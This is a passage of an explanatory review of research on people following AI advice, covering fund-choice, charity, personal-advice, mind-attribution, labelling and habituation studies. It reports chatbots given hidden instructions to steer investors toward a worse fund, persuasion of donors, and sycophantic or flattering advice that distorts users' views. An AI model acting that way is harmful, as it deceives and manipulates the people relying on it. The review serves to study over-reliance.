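|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay human adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional human adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised that share by more than 23 percentage points or lowered it by 29, depending on its instructions. Knowing that the bank had a financial interest did not make people significantly more resistant to the advice. However, participants did not know which fund would earn the bank its bonus, so they had reason to be suspicious but could not tell which way to correct.

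When the neutral chatbot promoted the worse fund, it prevented at least 46% of the good choices people would otherwise have made (29.3 ÷ 63.7). This is over-reliance in the narrow sense, and the figure falls between the 28% for hotel reviews and the minimum of 57% for Shaw and Nave's puzzles. Lay advisers who promoted the worse fund prevented at least 23% of good choices.

The chatbot's advantage over professionals is less certain. It was about 6 points more effective at promoting the better fund and 4 points more effective at promoting the worse one, but neither difference was statistically significant, though the first came close. The professionals were also people who had listed financial advice as their job on a recruitment site, and they had to work by text chat.

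Greubel and colleagues tried to explain the difference by asking GPT-5 mini to rate how persuasive each conversation was. The chatbot's conversations scored higher, and in some analyses these higher scores accounted for much of its greater success. But the chatbot was also based on GPT-5 mini, so the model may have given higher scores to its own style of writing.

Bad advice swayed even investors who mostly chose well without help. Among those for whom B was better, 87.7% chose it without help, but only 48.4% did so when the neutral chatbot promoted A. Greubel and colleagues question whether financial literacy would be enough to protect people. Many in this group may have chosen B because its percentage fee was lower, without working out the total cost. If so, they had no strong reason to stick with B when the chatbot promoted A.

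Participants also had little money at stake. Under the payment formula, if the index grew at its average rate, someone who invested all 100 units would lose about 6 pence by choosing the worse fund, and nobody would lose more than about 9 pence. By the rule in the previous section, few people would do the arithmetic to save so little. A small difference in annual fees becomes a large sum only over decades, so a saver choosing a pension has much more reason to check but may not realise it.

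Following the chatbot could also have been reasonable. If it promoted the better fund in a share q of cases, people would choose well

34.4% + 52.8% × q

of the time, which is more often than without advice as long as q is above about 55%. When Greubel and colleagues asked the model to find the better fund, without telling it which to promote, it was right 99% of the time. Most of the harm came from the hidden instruction, which investors had no way of seeing.

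### Giving to charity

In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI could persuade people to give away money. Participants talked by text with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. A comparison group had a conversation unrelated to the charity. Everyone then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate.

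People who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average than the comparison group, while those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The claim that AI was more than three times as effective rests on these figures. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference between the AI and the canvassers is more certain. The AI persuaded slightly more people to donate than the canvassers did, and its donors gave more.

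Professional canvassers might be at less of a disadvantage in person or by phone, where they usually work and can build rapport in ways that text doesn't allow. The AI's effect did not last. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another £1 bonus, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

These donations show influence on a real action, but they aren't evidence of over-reliance. Giving a few pence to a children's charity is not a mistake, and participants had not asked for help with a decision. They also didn't know whether they were talking to an AI, so they can't have donated out of deference to AI.

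### Personal decisions

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, studied decisions with larger consequences. Working for the UK government's AI Security Institute, they recruited 2,302 people representative of the British population. Most discussed a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. A control group talked to it about their hobbies. The researchers told everyone that the advice came from an LLM and to treat it with caution.

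Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. People followed advice with serious consequences about as often as trivial suggestions. Even among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice.

Three quarters of participants said they followed the chatbot's advice, but some may have counted things they were already planning to do, so the figure doesn't show how many people the chatbot led to act differently. Someone who is told to exercise more and then takes a walk she had already planned can truthfully say she followed the advice. To measure the effect on behaviour, researchers would need a comparison group with the same problems who received no advice, or advice from a friend. The hobby group isn't a suitable comparison because trying a new recipe is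 a different sort of act from confronting a manager.

Luettgau and colleagues randomly varied whether the chatbot had personal information about the participant, including answers to questions about the problem. Giving the chatbot this information raised the share of participants who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The effect is small, but the comparison is fair because both groups discussed the same kinds of problem.

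In the British trial, discussing a problem with a chatbot temporarily lowered people's well-being compared with discussing a hobby with one, but there was no lasting difference between the groups. The short-term drop may only mean that problems are less pleasant to think about than hobbies. In another experiment, *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people felt better after talking to a chatbot than after writing in a journal for the same length of time. The two results are compatible because the British trial compared two kinds of chatbot conversation. It found that advice brought no lasting benefit beyond a casual chat, but did not test whether either was better than no conversation.

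Whether these participants over-relied on the chatbot depends mostly on the quality of its advice. A safety filter checked every message, and the researchers reviewed the flagged ones, judging that 0.09% of all messages contained potentially harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such message. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts compared LLM advice on well-being with the most popular Reddit replies, without knowing which was which. They ranked the LLMs' advice higher overall and considered it more effective. Following advice of this quality would often be sensible.

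But advice can be safe and still be wrong for the person who receives it. A suggestion to leave a dull job might pass any safety check, yet be a mistake for someone with a sick child and good health insurance through that job. A safety filter may also miss sycophancy. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic advice affected how people felt about their relationships with others. If a chatbot tells a user only that she is right about an argument with her sister, she may act on a one-sided view of it, even if nothing the chatbot wrote was dangerous.

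### Conversations outside experiments

In all of these studies, researchers chose the topics. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis by Anthropic, instead used 1.5 million conversations that people had chosen to have with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. It looked for signs of what it calls disempowerment, including cases where users might form distorted beliefs or hand over their judgments and actions to the AI.

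About 0.076% of conversations, or one in 1,300, had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, classified in the analysis as a factor that can make disempowerment worse. Disempowerment appeared to have actually happened less often than the potential for it occurred.

Anthropic calculates that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorting reality and 300,000 with severely vulnerable users. This assumes that people use the chatbot as they use Claude. About 40% of the Claude conversations were in technical areas such as software development, where the risk was minimal. If those carried no risk, the rate of severe potential for distorting reality would be about one in 800 among the rest, and a chatbot that people used mainly for personal matters could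 have a higher rate than Claude. The figures count conversations rather than people, so they don't show whether many users had one such conversation or a few users had many.

As Claude's developer, Anthropic can study conversations that independent researchers can't see. But it has a commercial interest in how harmful Claude appears, and outsiders can't easily check its classifications against the original conversations. The conversations also come from one week in December, which may not be typical of the year.

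Transcripts also don't show what users do after they close the chat. If Claude drafts a message ending a relationship and the user thanks it, researchers can record that she seemed to accept the draft, but they can't tell whether she sent it unchanged, rewrote it or decided not to send it. Luettgau and colleagues could ask people what they did, although they had to rely on self-reports.

The rates do not measure over-reliance in general, because a vulnerable person can ask for help and receive good advice, and a conversation with nothing troubling in it can still lead to a bad decision. For example, a programmer who accepts faulty code from Claude without reading it has over-relied on it, but the analysis would probably count him among the low-risk technical users.

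## Whether people must see a mind in the model to follow it

People might follow chatbots' advice because they see a mind in them. Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* that humans evolved to see minds too readily, because missing a lion in the grass is much more dangerous than mistaking the wind for one. Conversation is an especially strong sign of a mind, since until recently only people could converse. Reinecke and colleagues expect people who see chatbots as humanlike to trust them more, whether their answers are right or wrong.

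If people follow LLMs because they see a mind in the model, teaching them that an LLM is only a program should reduce over-reliance. If they follow LLMs for other reasons, the lesson may change their beliefs about chatbots without reducing how much they rely on them.

Mind attribution is psychologists' term for a person's belief that something has mental states. When people rate many mental abilities, their answers tend to fall into two groups: intelligence, which includes reasoning, memory and planning, and experience, which includes feelings and consciousness. People can credit an LLM with a lot of one and very little of the other.

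The idea that people follow LLMs because they see a mind in them could mean any of three things:

- **Mind attribution predicts following.** People who see more of a mind in an LLM take its advice more often. Researchers can test this by measuring people's beliefs and watching their choices.
- **Mind attribution causes following.** The same person would take more advice if she came to see more of a mind in the LLM. To test this, researchers have to change people's beliefs.
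- **Following depends on mind attribution.** People who see no mind in the LLM don't take its advice. Researchers can refute this by finding people who see no mind and follow the advice anyway.

Seeing a mind in the model could make people more likely to follow its advice, even if they would sometimes follow it without seeing one.

### Which beliefs predict following

*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) tested whether people's beliefs about an LLM's mind predict how often they take its advice. The researchers recruited 410 American adults in the summer of 2024 and asked them 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they thought was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice came from people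 who had answered the same questions earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy.

The advice was right 62.5% of the time, and participants' first answers 62.7%. When the two conflicted, on 38.6% of questions, participants switched to the advice 58.3% of the time. Their accuracy rose only to 63.1%, so they must have switched to wrong answers almost as often as to right ones. These averages imply that participants gave up about 57% of their right answers when the advice was wrong, twice the share in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment. But they thought the advice came from ChatGPT, which they could reasonably expect to be more accurate about populations than they were.

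Participants also rated ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness, ten abilities related to intelligence, and ten feelings, all on scales from 1 to 100. About half gave these ratings before the population questions and the rest afterwards.

| What participants rated | Average rating | Link with switching to the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | 21.5 | None, or slightly negative |
| Intelligence | 59.4 | Positive |
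| Experience (feelings such as happiness and fear) | 12.3 | Slightly negative |

People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious did not take its advice more often. The correlation was r = −0.10, so consciousness ratings accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how often people took the advice. In a Bayesian analysis, the results were about 50 times more likely if there was no link than if there was a positive one. The analysis could not distinguish between no link and a slightly negative one.

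Intelligence ratings did predict switching. Among people who thought ChatGPT had almost no feelings, those who rated its intelligence 25 points higher switched about 8 percentage points more often.

Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional AI as volatile or biased, which would explain why those who credited it with more feelings took slightly less advice. The signs that make a chatbot seem conscious may also differ from those that make it seem reliable. *AI models as consciousness attributors* (2026) describes a survey in which an LLM's emotional expression and reflection on its own thinking did more to make it seem conscious than its apparent knowledge did. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (2026) gives "I might be wrong" as an example of such reflection. That kind of wording can also make people more cautious about an answer, as the section on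 remedies described, so it could make a chatbot seem more conscious while making its advice seem less worth taking.

### Saying that one trusts an AI

People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (r = 0.25), but they did not follow it more. People who said they trusted it more switched more often (r = 0.41). If belief in consciousness affected switching only by raising trust, the correlation between consciousness ratings and switching should have been about +0.10 (0.25 × 0.41), but it was −0.10.

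The mismatch may arise because some people give high ratings to almost anything. They would tend to rate both consciousness and trust highly, so the two ratings would correlate even if neither belief affected the other. This habit wouldn't affect switching, because switching isn't a rating.

Much of the evidence for the claim that seeing a mind in a model leads to over-reliance consists of ratings. Reinecke and colleagues cite an experiment by Cohn and colleagues in which people who saw a simulated LLM as more humanlike also rated it as more trustworthy. That result is compatible with Colombatto and colleagues' finding, but it doesn't show that those people would have followed more wrong advice.

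### What the correlations leave open

Colombatto and colleagues did not try to change anyone's beliefs, so their results can't show whether crediting ChatGPT with intelligence made people follow it. Enthusiasm for technology might lead people both to rate its intelligence highly and to take its advice. Or taking the advice might have led people to think ChatGPT was intelligent. Intelligence ratings were about the same whether people gave them before or after the population questions, which makes the second explanation less likely.

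Believing that ChatGPT is conscious could still affect whether people take its advice, even though the experiment found no positive link between the two. The belief could make people trust its good intentions but doubt its accuracy, and these effects could cancel out. The experiment also included few people who firmly believed that ChatGPT was conscious. Half of the participants chose 6 or less out of 100, so the comparison was largely between people who ruled out consciousness and people who thought it barely possible.

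Population questions are also a poor test of whether an adviser's feelings matter to people who take its advice. An adviser doesn't need feelings to know that Germany has more people than Colombia, but someone asking whether to forgive her sister may care whether her adviser understands what it is like to be hurt. Colombatto and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs about an AI's emotions may matter more in questions about relationships or mental health. Their results therefore can't show whether people in the British trial followed GPT-4o's personal advice because they thought it understood them.

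### How many people see a conscious mind

In an earlier survey, Colombatto and Fleming asked 300 Americans the same question about ChatGPT's consciousness, and two thirds thought it had at least some. In the University of Waterloo's announcement, Colombatto said that for most of the public, AI consciousness is "already a reality".

That overstates the result, because it counts anyone who chose a number above 1 on the 100-point scale. Someone who chose 5 probably meant they couldn't rule out consciousness. In the later experiment, the equivalent share was 57%, and the average rating had fallen from 25.6 to 21.5 in about a year. Colombatto and colleagues suspect the difference came from recruiting different kinds of people, not from a change in public opinion.

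The two studies also differ on chatbot use. In the survey, people who used ChatGPT more thought it was more conscious. The experiment found no such link with chatbot use, but people who used companion apps such as Replika more did think ChatGPT was more conscious. They also took less of its advice. If belief in a conscious mind were the main reason for following an AI, they should have taken more.

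### Giving a machine a name and a voice

To test whether seeing a mind in a machine makes people follow it, researchers have to make the machine seem more or less humanlike and see what people do. Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), in *The Mind in the Machine*, did this with 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. Another had a car that could steer itself and control its own speed. The rest had the same self-driving car with a name, Iris, and a recorded female voice.

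Towards the end of the drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit the participant's car. The people with Iris stayed calmer than those with the nameless self-driving car, judging by their heart rates and by how startled they looked on video. They also blamed the car less. However, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted it. This is the reverse of Colombatto and colleagues' result, in which seeing a conscious mind was associated with stated trust but not with behaviour.

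Waytz and colleagues conclude that people trust technology more when it seems to have a humanlike mind. But three of the four questions they asked about the car's mind concerned competence: how smart it was, how well it could anticipate events and how well it could plan a route. They didn't ask whether the car had emotions. Their fourth question was how well it could feel what was happening around it, which a driver could take as a question about sensors.

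The results also don't show that seeing a mind in the car calmed people. Participants gave the nameless self-driving car much higher mind ratings than the ordinary car, yet they were no calmer in it. In Waytz and colleagues' analysis, mind ratings could account for the differences in trust, but the analysis combined all three cars, so part of that result may come from the large gap between the ordinary car and the other two. The named car also spoke to drivers, while in the nameless car the experimenter gave the same information in person, and a pleasant voice might relax a driver who doesn't think it belongs to anyone.

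The experiment shows that humanlike features can affect how people react to a machine, but staying calm in a crash differs from following a recommendation. The earlier finding that people agreed more often with a warm chatbot's wrong answers is closer to over-reliance, but it has the same ambiguity, since people may find friendliness persuasive without believing that the chatbot has feelings.

### Presenting an LLM as a companion

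Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tried to change people's beliefs about LLMs without changing the LLM. In November 2024, they randomly assigned 470 Americans without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos or none. The videos presented LLMs as machines, tools or companions, but used similar graphics and the same narrator. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities.

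People who watched the companion video rated LLMs higher than everyone else did on cognitive abilities such as reasoning (5.00 versus 4.47) and on emotional ones (2.15 versus 1.62). They gave almost the same ratings as everyone else for bodily sensations such as tiredness. The differences in cognitive and emotional ratings remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities mentioned in the video, which suggests that participants were not just repeating what they had heard.

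Seeing more of a mind in LLMs did not make people trust them more. On another seven-point scale, trust in an LLM's output averaged 4.31 among people who had watched the companion video and 4.77 among those who had watched the tool video.

The first study did not measure reliance, but a second did. In August 2025, 604 people watched the same videos or none, then answered eight factual questions with the help of an invented LLM called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One answer stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that the government had completely banned diving there.

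| Video | Gave the same answer as Theta |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| LLMs as machines | 75.1% |
| LLMs as tools | 74.4% |
| LLMs as companions | 76.6% |

These differences could easily be due to chance. The companion video again led people to see more of a mind in LLMs, but it had no detectable effect on how often they gave Theta's answers.

This is weak evidence against causation, though, because the expected effect was small. In the second study, a participant who rated LLMs one point higher for cognitive abilities had about 18% higher odds of giving Theta's answer. If the ratings caused this, the half-point rise that the companion video produced in the first study would increase agreement by only about 1.5 percentage points. Chen and colleagues would have needed many more participants to detect an increase that small. Their result makes a large effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a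 small one.

Chen and colleagues also measured agreement without first asking people for their own answers, so some of it was probably coincidence. The researchers had chosen questions with surprising answers, which people were likely to get wrong on their own, and this may be why people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong (79.7%) than when it was right (70.7%).

Ratings of the LLM's emotional capacities did not significantly predict agreement with it. Two separate experiments have now found that people who credit an LLM with more intelligence follow it more, and neither found the same for feelings.

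The machine video did make people more careful with answers that contradicted themselves. Those who had watched it gave Theta's answer 57% of the time in those cases, compared with 62% across all groups. But in the first study, the machine video did not lower people's ratings of an LLM's mental capacities compared with no video. It may have made people more alert to faults without changing how much of a mind they saw. Theta's contradictory answers were also right as often as its consistent ones, so noticing a contradiction didn't help participants choose the right answer. Noticing contradictions would be more useful outside the experiment if they were a sign of error there.

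### Social rules without belief in a mind

People can also treat a machine as if it had a mind while knowing that it doesn't. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed experiments in which people applied social rules to computers. In some, people who had used a computer rated its performance higher when they gave the ratings on that computer than on a different one, as if to avoid hurting its feelings. In others, people returned favours to computers and applied gender stereotypes to them.

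Nass and Moon think these results arise because people follow social habits without considering whether the habits make sense. They argue that a belief in the computer's humanity can't explain the results. Someone who thanks a cash machine, for example, probably doesn't think it feels appreciated. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) note that people can be polite to a computer without realizing it.

*The Embodied Hijack* (2026) cites a review that found users regularly described artificial systems as having beliefs and goals, even though they acknowledged that the systems had neither. They did this most reliably when a system used language and responded to what they said.

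Nass and Moon describe an experiment that bears more directly on following advice than politeness does. People thought that a television set presented as a specialist provided better content than one presented as a generalist. They are unlikely to have believed that a television had expertise in any ordinary sense. Instead, they seem to have applied a rule that usually works with people, which is to listen to specialists. If people react to a chatbot in the same way, a confident and professional tone could make them follow its advice even if they would deny, when asked, that it knew anything.

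These findings make it harder to interpret what people say about an LLM's mind. A participant might rate its consciousness at 1 out of 100 and still respond to its apology as she would to a person's. Colombatto and colleagues note that they relied on self-reports, and that behaviour might reveal beliefs a questionnaire misses. But if behaving politely towards a chatbot counts as seeing a mind in it, researchers can no longer use mind attribution to explain that behaviour, because the explanation would be circular.

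### Telling people that an AI wrote the message

Readers who don't know who wrote a message may assume a person did. A label can correct that assumption, so labelling experiments test whether messages lose their influence once readers know an AI wrote them.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) asked 1,601 Americans for their opinion on one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes, before and after they read a message supporting it. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but the researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written theirs, told others that a human policy expert had, and did not tell the rest who wrote it.

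Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points out of 100 on average, and the label made no significant difference. Support rose 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human label, and 0.1 points more than with no label. Nearly 95% of people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain why it made no significant difference. Among participants who saw no label, 39% thought a person had written the message and 31% thought an AI had.

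Messages labeled as AI-written may still persuade somewhat less than messages labeled as human-written. The 95% confidence interval includes a reduction of up to 2.9 points, about 30% of the average effect. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded people who did not believe their label, the gap grew to 1.8 points and came close to statistical significance. Older participants responded about 3 points less to the AI label than to the human one. But a law requiring labels would mostly add them to messages that now have none, and the confidence interval rules out a reduction of more than about 1.7 points for the AI label compared with no label.

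Other experiments have found a clearer penalty for AI sources. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, describes one in which people found arguments less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them, especially compared with arguments attributed to a human expert. In another, people liked vaccine messages less when they thought they came from an AI instead of a health authority. In a third, people rated an adviser as less competent after learning that it was an AI, but their opinion of the advice and their intention to use it didn't change.

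These results may differ partly because the researchers measured different things. People may judge an argument less persuasive because an AI wrote it but change their opinion as much as anyone else. Similarly, Landes and colleagues found that participants given moral advice trusted the philosopher more than ChatGPT but followed both equally.

The type of message probably matters too. Gallegos and colleagues used messages full of evidence and logical argument, about policies on which most people had no strong opinion. A statistic about college sports is equally relevant whether a person or a program supplies it, but a story about losing a job is much less persuasive if the reader knows that the writer never had one. Gallegos and colleagues expect labels to matter more for messages that sound more human.

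The experiment showed that readers don't need to believe in a human author to be persuaded, but it did not directly test whether they must see a mind in the model. Someone who learns that an AI wrote a message may still think that the AI reasons well, and the label encouraged this by describing the AI as an expert. A label that described it as a text predictor might have had a different effect.

### What "without seeing a mind" can mean

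People don't have to think an LLM is conscious to follow its advice. In Colombatto and colleagues' experiment, 43% of participants gave ChatGPT the lowest possible rating for consciousness. Participants who gave higher ratings were slightly less likely to switch to ChatGPT's answer, so those who gave the lowest rating probably switched around 60% of the time when the advice conflicted with their own answer, at least as often as the others.

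But most participants credited ChatGPT with some intelligence, and those who credited it with more took more of its advice. Someone can believe that an LLM reasons, remembers and plans but feels nothing. Whether that counts as seeing a mind in it depends on whether a mind requires feelings or consciousness. So two researchers could look at the same answers and disagree about whether people follow LLMs without attributing a mind to them.

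It is also unclear what people mean when they say ChatGPT "knows" something. People say a phone knows where they are without thinking it has thoughts. Several of the abilities that Colombatto and colleagues counted as intelligence, including knowing and memory, could also describe a good reference book. Participants who rated ChatGPT highly on these abilities may have meant only that they expected it to answer population questions correctly. In that case, the link between intelligence ratings and switching shows that people follow advisers they expect to be right, as they would follow a calculator.

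Researchers could tell everyone that a system is right 80% of the time, but describe it to some people as a program that looks up stored answers and to others as one that reasons. If the second group followed its advice more, the system's apparent intelligence would influence people's reliance on it beyond the effect of its expected accuracy.

Research on other kinds of decision support suggests that expecting advice to be accurate can be enough for people to follow it. The pilots Mosier studied and the radiologists Dratsch and colleagues studied followed wrong advice from systems that did not converse or express feelings. Some of these professionals may have seen a mind in the software, but they expected it to work, which was a simpler reason to follow it.

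For factual questions, reminding users that a chatbot has no feelings would probably do little to reduce over-reliance, since many already believe this and follow its advice anyway. Telling them which questions it tends to get wrong addresses their belief about its accuracy, which seems to matter more. Personal advice may be different. A man deciding whether to leave his wife might reject a chatbot's advice because it has never loved anyone, or prefer it to a friend's because it has no side to take. To find out which reaction is more common, researchers would need to measure people's beliefs about a chatbot's feelings before they ask it for personal advice, then track what they do.

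## How expectations of machines change

A man who would reject a chatbot's advice about his marriage today might accept it in five years. He might get used to the idea, find that chatbots help him with smaller problems, or notice that his friends consult them. He might also stop objecting without liking the idea any better, or change his mind about what kind of adviser people need. Researchers have tested some of these explanations, but others still rest mostly on argument.

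### Use, approval and objection

The number of people who use a technology, the number who approve of it and the number who object to it can change separately, although people often treat wider use as a sign of public acceptance. In a hypothetical survey, researchers ask 100 people about chatbots that pass moral judgement on their users, then ask the same people again three years later.

| | First survey | Three years later |
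|---|---|---|
| Use such a chatbot | 20 | 50 |
| Approve of it | 15 | 15 |
| Object to it | 60 | 35 |
| Have no view either way | 25 | 50 |

Use has more than doubled and the number of people who object has fallen by 25, but approval is the same as it was at the start. The simplest reading is that 25 people went from objecting to having no opinion. A company would be wrong to cite the first row as proof of public enthusiasm.

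An objection can also be a feeling, a judgement or both. Someone who shuddered the first time a chatbot wrote "I love you" may feel nothing the tenth time, yet still think companies shouldn't build chatbots that write it.

### Getting used to it

Habituation is the weakening of a reaction through repeated exposure. If habituation alone is at work, a person's unease about a chatbot fades even though they have learned nothing new about it and gained nothing from it.

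Whether unease can fade in this way depends partly on what causes it. Torkamaan, Barbu and Ziegler (2019), in *How Can They Know That?*, asked 171 people to imagine receiving online recommendations in nine situations and to rate how creepy each would feel, from 1 to 5. In one, someone searches for a film on a desktop computer and finds it at the top of a streaming app a few hours later. In others, the recommendation matches the person's needs exactly, or relates to something they have just been talking about, with no clear reason why the system would know.

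| Average creepiness (1–5) | Films | Hotels | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the recommendation unclear | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Recommendation very accurate | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Recommendation appears on another platform | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

An unclear reason was the creepiest feature in all three areas. Accuracy caused much less unease, except in recommendations about health.

This suggests that some unease would fade once people learned how a system works, which is different from habituation. A woman disturbed when a chatbot brings up her divorce might relax after learning that it keeps notes from earlier conversations. But explanations can also increase unease. Torkamaan and colleagues cite a study of online advertising by Eslami and colleagues, which found that both vague and very specific explanations of why an advertisement had appeared could seem creepy. The specific ones probably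 made people realise how closely companies were tracking them.

Participants said that a creepy recommendation would worsen their impression of the platform (2.66, where 3 meant no change), but would hardly change their opinion of how useful recommendations are (3.01) or their willingness to buy something that met their needs exactly (3.09). People who feel this way may keep using a system that unsettles them, and so get the repeated exposure that habituation requires.

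Participants rated each situation only once, so the experiment identifies causes of unease but does not show whether the unease wears off. *Creepy Technology* (2021) introduced a questionnaire on how creepy a technology seems at a first encounter. Researchers could give it to the same people again after six months of use, but they would have to keep track of anyone who stopped using the technology, because dropouts can lower the average even if nobody's reaction weakens. For example, if five of ten users rate a chatbot 5 for creepiness and the other five rate it 2, the average is 3.5. If three of the users who rated it 5 leave, the average among the remaining seven falls to 2.9.

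### Finding that it helps

People can also change their minds when a machine is more helpful than they expected. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that this happens with emotional support, commonly starting by accident. A woman asks a chatbot to help word an apology to her partner and mentions that she feels guilty. It replies sympathetically, which she finds surprisingly comforting, and the next time she is upset she is more likely to open the chatbot than to ring a friend. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices influence later ones.

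If they are right, people can get past an objection without reconsidering it. Someone who thinks confiding in a machine is pathetic would not download a companion app, but she might ask a chatbot for help with a difficult email. In a nationally representative American survey that Shi and colleagues cite, about a quarter of users had turned to AI for emotional support. Such support makes up only about 3% of interactions on general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Claude.

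Their main evidence comes from a study run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers assigned some participants to talk about personal matters and others to talk about non-personal ones, and let the rest choose. At the start and end of the study, the researchers asked all participants whether they would prefer to talk to a human or an AI about personal issues.

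| Topic of the daily conversations | Preference for a human | Preference for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Down 10.3% | Up 11.6% |
| Open-ended | Down 5.4% | Up 9.5% |
| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

Participants preferred humans at the start. Those in the non-personal group talked daily with the same chatbot as everyone else, but their preferences hardly changed, so growing familiarity with ChatGPT can't explain the shift in the other two groups. Exposure alone had little effect in Shi and colleagues' comparison, although they describe path dependence as "a feature of ordinary exposure". For their preferences to shift, people seem to have needed to discuss personal matters with the chatbot, or at least to be free to do so.

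This fits the idea that people changed because the conversations helped. But participants in the personal group may have got used to confiding in a machine, whether or not it did them any good. One way to separate these explanations would be to check whether the people who found the conversations most helpful also changed most. After a month of telling a chatbot about their lives, participants may also have been reluctant to say that they would rather not have done so. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that stated preferences may not match behaviour, and the study doesn't show that anyone confided less in friends.

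In some studies, people were pleasantly surprised by AI's emotional responses and often rated them as more supportive than human ones. In one experiment, Yin and colleagues found that AI responses could make people feel heard, but less so when they were labelled as AI. People apparently still had some reservations about AI even when its response was good.

People can also feel helped by a chatbot without being helped. Shi and colleagues point out that companies have an incentive to make chatbots agreeable and flattering because this keeps people talking. A user could come to prefer a chatbot to her friends mainly because her friends sometimes tell her she is wrong.

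### Seeing other people use it

People often judge what is normal by looking at others. Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, what people believe others do, from injunctive norms, what they believe others approve of. If recommendations on social media affect either belief, they might make a disturbing use of AI seem ordinary.

Geber and Stahel (2026), in *Recommended to you*, tested this with digital immortality, the use of chatbots or avatars to let people interact with someone who has died. They showed 1,021 social media users in Switzerland a post that either supported or opposed the idea. Three groups each saw a different label, which said the post was recommended by an online friend, by an algorithm, or by an algorithm because it was the most read. A fourth group saw no label. Participants then estimated how many people in their own circle, and how many social media users, discussed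 or would consider digital immortality, and how many approved of it.

The labels made no significant difference to any of these estimates, and the sample was large enough to detect a small effect. But many participants seem to have barely noticed the labels. Geber and Stahel asked participants whether they agreed that social contacts had recommended the post. Those who had seen the friend label averaged 3.03 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with about 2 in the other groups, but this was still on the side of disagreement. The friend was also imaginary. The result counts against the idea that one recommendation can make a practice seem normal, but watching several real friends talk to simulations of their dead parents could have a much stronger effect.

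Participants who gave their own circle higher ratings for doing or approving of such things were more willing themselves. Each extra point went with about 0.2 points more willingness, after allowing for attitudes to digital immortality and other factors. Beliefs about social media users in general had no significant link with willingness. People may take their cue from those close to them, but the link could also run the other way. Someone who wants a digital copy of her mother may assume that her friends would want one too.

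Participants also seem to have thought that others were keener on digital immortality than they were. Their own willingness to consider it or provide data for a digital copy averaged 1.78 out of 7. They gave their own circle 2.14 and social media users 3.00. The questions differed in wording, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. But everyone in the sample used social media, which suggests that they overestimated how far people like themselves had accepted the idea. If so, people might go along with a practice that most of them privately dislike because each believes the others are comfortable with it.

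### Giving up the objection

People can also stop objecting because they think objecting is pointless. The legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog expects the public either to get used to new forms of data collection or to develop a "begrudging and fatalistic acceptance" of them. His prediction is quoted in *Creeping in*, a commentary by AIGG, a firm that offers training on AI.

A person with an objection will usually voice it only if

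chance that objecting works × value of success > cost of objecting

Suppose an employer introduces software that scores the tone of its staff's phone calls. One employee hates it and would pay $500 to be rid of it. She thinks a complaint has a 1% chance of success, so complaining is worth $5 to her. The time and awkwardness would cost her the equivalent of $20, so she keeps quiet. If ten colleagues complained with her and this raised the chance to 10%, complaining would be worth $50 and she would do it. But her colleagues may be making the same calculation, and each person's silence makes the others less hopeful. Complaints could disappear from the office without anyone coming to like the software.

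Counting users or complaints therefore cannot distinguish resignation from approval. Researchers could tell them apart by surveying people on whether they would remove the technology if they could do so easily and without penalty. People who had come to like it, or no longer minded it, would keep it, while those who had resigned themselves to it would remove it.

AIGG's main example is the spread of surveillance cameras in public places, which people came to accept as part of everyday life. But the example doesn't show how many people accepted the cameras out of resignation, since some may have decided that the cameras made them safer. Hartzog's claim is a plausible prediction, but the commentary includes no measurements of resignation to support it.

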